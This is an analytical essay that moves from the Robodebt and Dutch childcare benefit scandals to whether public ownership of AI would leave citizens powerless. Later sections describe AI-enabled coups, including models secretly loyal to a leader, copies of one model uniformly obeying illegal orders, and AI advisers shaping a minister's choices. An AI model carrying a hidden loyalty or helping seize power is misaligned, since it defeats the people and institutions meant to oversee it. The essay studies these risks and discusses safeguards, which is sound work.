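The department had evidence of the error before the scheme began. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the official summary of the inquiry's report in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, but a method that was nearly always wrong needed more study before anyone sent out bills.

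### What Cabinet was told

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy, and the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and devised Robodebt. In late 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Her colleagues repeated the objection in January 2015, and Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison.

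The version that Morrison signed in February still said that the plan needed new legislation. The version that a Cabinet committee considered in March no longer included that warning. It did not mention averaging and assured ministers that the department's method of assessing income would not change. It promised savings of about $1 billion from some 867,000 reviews, and the committee approved it.

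Two official investigations reached different conclusions about who was to blame. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Cabinet. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered only whether anyone had engaged in corrupt conduct. In 2026 it found that Withnell had, by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services, but that Morrison had not.

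In the usual account of the delegation problem, an agent pursues its own aims at the principal's expense. These officials, however, were trying hard to deliver the savings ministers had publicly demanded, and they left out the fact that would have prevented them from doing so. A minister who rewards good news therefore has to seek out bad news, and staff lower in the department had plenty of it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, according to the Royal Commission, did not engage with her concerns.

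Shortly before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. After a public outcry, the department required staff to complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. This could not have solved the problem, because the system kept the same faulty method.

### A tribunal and an ombudsman

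People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and the manager responsible for appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. But the ruling settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions, so other recipients could hardly use it. Losing such a case cost the department a few thousand dollars, while an appeal could have led to a court judgment that covered everyone.

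The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a better chance of stopping the scheme. He opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked for the departments' legal advice. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a new opinion that reached the opposite conclusion. Social Services claimed the two differed because Human Services had adjusted the scheme, but the Royal Commission found this explanation false.

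Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, still had doubts about the scheme's legality. He told the inquiry that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Instead, his office removed the questions about legality from its final report and published a letter in which the head of Social Services vouched for the scheme.

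Ministers and officials then used the report to answer their critics. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*. Even in 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had found the system lawful, although he had left that question open. A watchdog that cannot settle whether a system is lawful can do harm by reporting on smaller questions. A citizen board like Oakland's would have faced the same risk, with less power to obtain documents.

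The departments also paid for outside advice that was critical of the scheme. Human Services hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 but never took delivery of its critical report. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

### The court case that ended it

Two women sued the government in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. After Madeleine Masterton filed the first case, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed most of the reason for a ruling. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income.

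That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with welfare law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. It conceded Amato's case the same month, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

A court could therefore do what the tribunal and the Ombudsman had not, but only because someone kept a case going. The government had been able to end each earlier dispute by dropping a single debt. Amato also needed lawyers willing to spend far more on her case than the debt was worth, and public money paid for them.

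### Debts and compensation

The scheme raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless*. That is an average of about $4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some went without food, and the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

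Victims received compensation in two stages. In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to refund more than $720 million, drop about $400 million in demands and pay $112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The compensation came to $280 for each of the 400,000 people covered. The Royal Commission had no power to award victims money, but it uncovered new evidence that led the claimants to reopen the case. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or $3,800 each on average (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

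SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, more than twice the savings Cabinet was promised. Much of that total seems to be debts that nobody owed. The two settlements added about $660 million in compensation and legal and administrative costs, which taxpayers have to pay.

The officials responsible lost much less. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the inquiry had referred to it, but reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It held its hearings in private and found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and by Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services who had misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither for prosecution because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial.

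### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did use machine learning. From 2013, a model gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials could not see why a family had received a high score.

The model selected parents for checks, but a rule written by people caused much of the harm. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them under this rule. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but it would not have made the rule less harsh.

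Dutch courts were also slower to help than the Australian Federal Court. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

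### What victims could have done to a private company

The table compares what happened after Robodebt with what Australians can generally do about a private company, such as a lender that sent out the same bills.

| Remedy | Robodebt | A private company |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling on a debt | Yes, in 2019 | Yes, and the company usually has to win in court before it can seize money |
| Class action | Yes, settled in 2020 and again in 2025–26 | Yes |
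| Large court-ordered penalty | None | Yes, if the company broke a law that carries one |
| Court review of whether a decision had a basis in public law | Yes | Usually not, since the contract decides |
| Public right to request internal documents | Yes, but not for Cabinet papers | Usually not |
| Royal commission | Yes, in 2022–23 | Yes, as with the banks in 2018 |
| Removal by voters | Yes, in 2022 | No, though customers may be able to leave |

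Compensation is not a special advantage of public ownership. IBTimes UK's *Australian Court Approves Toyota's A$750M Diesel Filter Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a court approved a $750 million settlement over defective filters in Toyota's diesel vehicles. That is more than Robodebt's victims won in June. Penalties are more useful against companies than against governments, because shareholders bear the cost. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, reports that the Federal Court ordered the bank ANZ to pay $250 million for widespread misconduct.

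The Australian government also had more power over people than a private lender would have had. It could take tax refunds without suing anyone and stop debtors from leaving the country. In 2016 parliament removed the six-year limit on collecting old welfare debts, and the Royal Commission recommended restoring it so that welfare recipients would not be worse off than other debtors. Recipients could not take their claims to another welfare agency either.

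The state's advantage comes from public law and elections. A company may do whatever its contracts and the general law allow, but a department needs a legal basis for each debt it raises. That is why one woman's case could undermine the entire scheme. If the government had hired a company to do the averaging, the debts would still have been the government's and Amato could still have won, but the inquiry would have had to get documents from one more organisation.

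Elections did much more to expose the scheme afterwards than to stop it. The governing coalition won the 2016 and 2019 elections while Robodebt was running. The scheme's victims were equal in number to about 3% of the electorate, and the government depended on them for little besides their votes. Many other voters may have liked the promise to crack down on welfare cheats. But the opposition promised a royal commission and set one up after winning in 2022. A new government has a strong motive to reveal what its rivals did in office, whereas a company's new managers seldom have such a motive to expose their predecessors.

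This is a reasonable argument for public ownership where an operator can hurt people who cannot leave, provided courts are independent and victims can get lawyers, but it gives little reason to expect elected control to prevent the harm. The last compensation came eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, which was too late for some victims.

### Rules that Australia still lacks

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear way to request a review. It also suggested a body that could audit such systems. With these measures in place, outside experts could have found the error in the averaging without waiting for a department to release its legal advice. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's numbered recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services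 Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services.

Three years later, the government had not published a draft law on automated decisions. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision about them, explain the decision and let them ask for a review. In November the Centre for Public Integrity, a think tank, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt (Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*). Its main example was a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The think tank says the tool often underestimates what they need and that assessors are not allowed to correct it.

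## Whether a state that owns AI still needs its citizens

The people billed under Robodebt could vote, but the Australian government needed little else from them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put most citizens in the same position. If AI produced most of a country's income and did most of the state's work, the government could neglect people without losing much. That might be true even if the public owned the AI.

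### The argument from dependence

The argument has five steps.

1. Governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people's taxes, work and obedience.
2. AI can take over more and more of what people now provide. It can earn taxable profits, process benefit claims, draft laws and watch for unrest.
3. Governments will use it in these ways because it is cheaper, and because a country that kept relying on people could fall behind its rivals.
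4. A government that needs people less has less to lose by ignoring them.
5. None of this requires anyone to abolish elections or courts, so people can keep their formal power while their effective influence shrinks.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their people for money and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who follow orders.

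Step 2 is a forecast about technology, and the speed of change is uncertain. Step 4 is a claim about politics, and pensioners are evidence against it. Most of them have stopped working and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. So votes can protect people the state doesn't need economically. But those votes count because election officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and AI might replace them too.

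The loss of influence could be hard to notice. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Crime and petty corruption might fall. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get necessities such as food and energy because AI systems would outbid them for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

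### What a strike would cost the state

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and a quarter of that work stops in protest, it loses 20% of its revenue. If only 10% of its revenue comes from those taxes, the same strike costs it 2.5%.

| Share of revenue that depends on work | Loss if a quarter of the work stops | Share of work that must stop to cost the state 20% |
|---|---|---|
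| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.5% | Impossible, since a total strike costs 10% |

A formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use to argue for new taxes on AI, indicates how the share could fall. It gives the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. At that share, if ε is 0.5, taxes on labour could raise at most 46% of national income. If labour's share fell to 10%, they could raise at most 9.5%, and a government that wanted to spend more would have to tax something other than labour or own assets that produce income.

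Public ownership of AI would not make the state depend on people's work again. Suppose private AI companies make $180 billion in profit and the state taxes half of it. The state also collects $10 billion from people's work, so work provides a tenth of its $100 billion in revenue, and a strike by a quarter of workers would cost it 2.5%. If the state then nationalises the companies, it receives all $180 billion. If it passes the extra $90 billion on to citizens, the same strike still costs it 2.5% of what it has left to spend. If it keeps the money, the strike costs it only 1.3%. Citizens could be much richer under public ownership, but they would gain no power to withhold anything the state needs.

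Payments to citizens also make citizens dependent on the state. If the state cuts its payments by a quarter, a household that gets 10% of its income from the state loses 2.5% of its income, while one that gets 80% loses 20%. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to share out AI wealth makes the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people, and gives it leverage over everyone it pays.

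Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" as a way to keep public finances stable without public ownership. When someone buys an answer from a model, a surcharge would go to the country where they use it, wherever the computers are. Only final customers would pay, not companies that use AI to make something else. As long as these customers spend their own wages, the state has a reason to care whether they earn wages. Once they mostly spend money from the state, the tax only recovers part of what the state paid out.

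The strike model leaves out the wages that strikers lose and the government's ability to borrow until they give up. It also treats all work as equally important. The engineers and electricians who keep data centres running might pay 1% of all taxes, but they could interrupt the AI income that provides most of the rest. Customers might also have some power if the AI earns its money from services that citizens buy and could boycott. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may bring down a government without costing it any revenue. So the model probably understates the power of a few people in vital jobs and overstates that of most other workers.

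### What oil did to democracy

A rentier state gets much of its income from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its population. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a precedent for a state that doesn't depend on its people's work. So do Irwin and colleagues, who claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on public jobs, services and subsidies. People there have material comforts but little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

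The best-known evidence comes from *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001). Countries usually become more democratic as they grow richer, and Ross asked whether oil wealth was an exception. In data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. Ross tested several explanations, including that governments with oil money may keep taxes low and hand out favours, so that people demand less, or may spend the money on police and soldiers.

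Ross's method pooled all the countries and years and relied mainly on differences between countries. If a kingdom finds oil and remains a kingdom, while a republic without oil remains a republic, comparing the two links oil with autocracy even though the discovery changed neither government. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, therefore assembled much longer records and followed each country over time, which removes the influence of anything constant within a country, such as its geography. One of their measures was the percentage of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals, which is close to the share in the strike model. They found no link between dependence on these resources and weaker democracy.

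O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, which used several statistical methods for long series of data. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that oil gives the government another source of money, so where a few families own most of the wealth, they have less fear that voters will tax it and less reason to back a coup. AI income might have a similar effect in a very unequal country.

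Following a country over time has a weakness too. If oil money keeps a king in power while neighbouring kings fall, his country's record shows no change, even though oil made the difference. Haber and Menaldo looked for democratic transitions that oil had held back, and found none. But in 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined their data and concluded that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry, and oil began to help autocrats stay in power.

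If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm began when states gained control of the income, which is a worrying precedent for public AI. But it applies mainly to countries that were autocracies when the money arrived, and gives less reason to think that a well-established democracy would collapse because it owned a profitable AI company.

### How Norway kept its taxpayers

Norway adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, long before it began producing oil in 1971. The state taxes oil and gas profits at 78% and owns about two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. Norway is also one of the most democratic countries in the world.

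Norway still depends on its taxpayers despite its oil income. The government puts that income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 a guideline has limited average withdrawals to the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. In recent years, withdrawals have paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the rest comes from ordinary taxes on people and businesses, so Norway is much nearer the top row of the strike table than the bottom one.

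Norway therefore can't show what happens when a democracy gets 90% of its revenue from something other than its people, only that a democracy can choose to continue to depend on their taxes. A state with large AI profits could also save most of the money, but its voters would have to keep choosing to forgo a lot of spending, because its legislature could abandon the policy at any time, as Norway's parliament could abandon its guideline. And if AI destroyed most jobs, there might not be enough wages left to tax.

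AI also differs from oil because it might staff a government as well as fund it. A government with oil money still has to hire clerks, teachers and police officers, who can leak documents, ignore an absurd instruction or go on strike. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil, their result is weak evidence about a government that no longer needs officials.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

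Leaders who try to seize power normally need many people to obey them. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but legislators got in and voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it partly credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police officers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

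In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who helps build a model could also give it a hidden loyalty, which would spread as the army and ministries adopted the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking, propaganda and planning while everyone else had weaker ones.

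AI systems could learn to refuse illegal orders, as good soldiers do, but copies of one model tend to behave alike, while soldiers decide separately. Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each human commander is 90% likely to obey. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten copies of a model that is also 90% likely to obey control the units, and all respond the same way, the chance is 90%. Real commanders influence one another, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but whether refusals are independent still matters a great deal.

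Public ownership changes who is best placed to attempt such a coup. A president who wants a private company to build a secretly loyal model has to persuade or threaten its managers, who could sue or go to the press. If a state agency builds the model, he may be able to appoint the managers himself. But a company's own executives could also attempt a coup, and legislators may find a public agency easier to inspect.

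Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards for both companies and governments. Developers should train models not to help with coups, and outside experts should test the models for hidden loyalties. Several institutions should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature that depended on the president for its AI would struggle to use it to investigate him.

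### One national project or several

A government might go further than owning one AI company among many and combine all the leading developers into a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The note defines a single project as one where only one organisation pretrains such models in the West. Several companies under strict rules would not count, even if each needed a licence to train a larger model.

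A single project would have no Western competitors to race, so it could spend more time on safety. But competition gives developers reasons to expose each other's mistakes and to publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond by combining its own developers and speeding up. If America had a comfortable lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage. However, a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might be hard to pause.

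The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large, spies could get in through its many employees and buildings.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western organisation would have the same expertise and incentives to discover the project's misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since there is only one president.

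The note concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, and its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on its writers' estimate that the risk of AI itself escaping human control and causing a catastrophe is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that rules can't stop companies from racing, could accept all the note's arguments about power and still prefer one project.

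A government could limit a central project to pretraining and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. But Forethought points out that these limits would only be policy, which a very powerful project might ignore. As the dependence argument suggests, a promise to supply models is safer when it comes from a company with competitors, because that company needs to sell its models to survive and would suffer from breaking the promise.

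Public ownership doesn't require a single project. Apertus, for example, is one model among many. The Sanders commission would leave the companies separate but hold half of the votes in each. Competition between them would therefore limit the commission's power less than it would limit a private owner's.

Several governments could also share an AGI project. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it describes most of the papers as closer to work in progress. One model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that America and other countries founded in 1964. In Forethought's podcast, Rose Hadshar discusses it as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government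 if progress sped up enough. Sharing the project would make it harder for one president to control it. But citizens would be further from the decisions, because they would have to persuade their own government, which would then have to persuade the others.

### Would private owners need people more?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that private owners may need citizens even less. A state needs its citizens' votes, at least while elections are fair, and voters can dismiss a government that neglects them. They can't dismiss the owners of a company whose AI works for other companies. Such a company may not need individual customers, and it could manage with few employees. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and lose any commercial reason to protect human welfare.

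This is a good reason to prefer public to private ownership if those are the only choices and the government is democratic. Private ownership still has one advantage, because companies that own the AI and a state that controls the police and the courts can each resist the other, whereas a state that owns the AI holds both kinds of power.

The reply gets weaker if officials rely on AI for advice. Suppose a new minister has promised voters more control over the state's AI. She asks her officials how to do it, and they consult the system she wants to change. Its answer is that most of the options would be slow, expensive and probably illegal. This may be true, or it may only reflect what the developers and the previous minister put into the system. If she has no other adviser who understands the subject, the minister's decisions will come from the same source as they did before voters replaced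 her predecessor.

Private ownership doesn't solve this problem. A government that asks a company's model how to regulate that company has an adviser with a conflict of interest. Under either form of ownership, the minister needs a second opinion from people or models that don't depend on the first adviser. Public ownership still has the advantage that voters can dismiss the government, but that power is worth much less without independent advice.

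### Courts and elections do not rest on labour alone

Another reply is that people's rights don't depend on whether the state profits from those people. Children and people too ill to work have legal protection, and courts rule in favour of claimants who cost the government money, as one eventually did over Robodebt. Judges have professional standards, politicians fear losing elections, and many officials believe in the law they apply. These motives don't disappear as soon as wages provide less of the state's revenue.

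Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily show that a state's need for its citizens is a stronger safeguard than voting, because every state so far has needed people. They suggest tracking how complicated laws become, how much courts and security forces use AI, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. It would count against their argument if officials relied more and more on AI but public opinion still changed policy as much as before.

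A court can still do its job when its judges use AI, as long as somebody can show when the AI is wrong. The danger is greatest if the welfare department, the judge and the claimant's lawyer all use the same model. An error in its interpretation of a law would then go uncorrected at every stage, much as ten copies of a model might all obey the same illegal order. But AI could also strengthen the courts. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer could use a model from another developer to check the department's calculations and find the relevant law. She would need access to the department's documents and a judge willing to reject his own model's conclusion.

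Elections are vulnerable even before anyone votes, because voters may get their information from AI, perhaps from a chatbot the government owns. A free vote would protect people only if they could easily consult other sources. This is a reason to keep a public model as one option among several, even if it is the best.

### Dividing the ownership

The remaining reply is that a country can divide ownership among the national government, regions, cities and cooperatives. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes something similar for AI governance as a whole, a federal arrangement in which several centres of authority check one another. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because of the power these systems have in practice.

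Divided ownership would help most against a seizure of power. A president who wanted to misuse ten separately owned systems would need the help of ten sets of managers, and any of them could warn the public. Divided ownership would also give other owners the means to check what the government's models were doing. But a determined national government might take over the systems. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes a liberal democracy able to distribute power, so it might fail in the countries that most need it.

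Dividing ownership does less to restore the state's need for its people. If a country gets 90% of its revenue from AI and splits the systems equally among ten regions, each may still get 90% of its revenue that way. A resident who moves away in protest costs her region only the small amount of tax she paid. Cooperatives are different if they depend on their members' fees or data. READ-COOP, for example, gets most of its income from archives and other users. A cooperative whose AI earned its money from outsiders would have little financial need for its members.

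A country could instead give each citizen shares in the AI companies and let the government tax the dividends. In the earlier example, citizens would receive the $180 billion and pay half in tax, leaving the government with the same $90 billion. The government would then have to justify a visible tax on its voters' income. But citizens would still have no work to withhold, and they couldn't withhold the tax if the companies deducted it before paying them, so their power would remain mostly political. Owning property also doesn't guarantee influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

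If ownership is divided, the owners also need different advisers. Many large investors already consult one of two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, on how to vote their shares. If ten cities asked the same AI model how to vote theirs, they might well vote alike, and whoever controlled the model would have much of the power that the country had tried to divide. The cities could guard against this by using models from different developers and employing people who can disagree with the models. That would cost more than sharing one system, and a city short of money would be tempted to cut this expense first.
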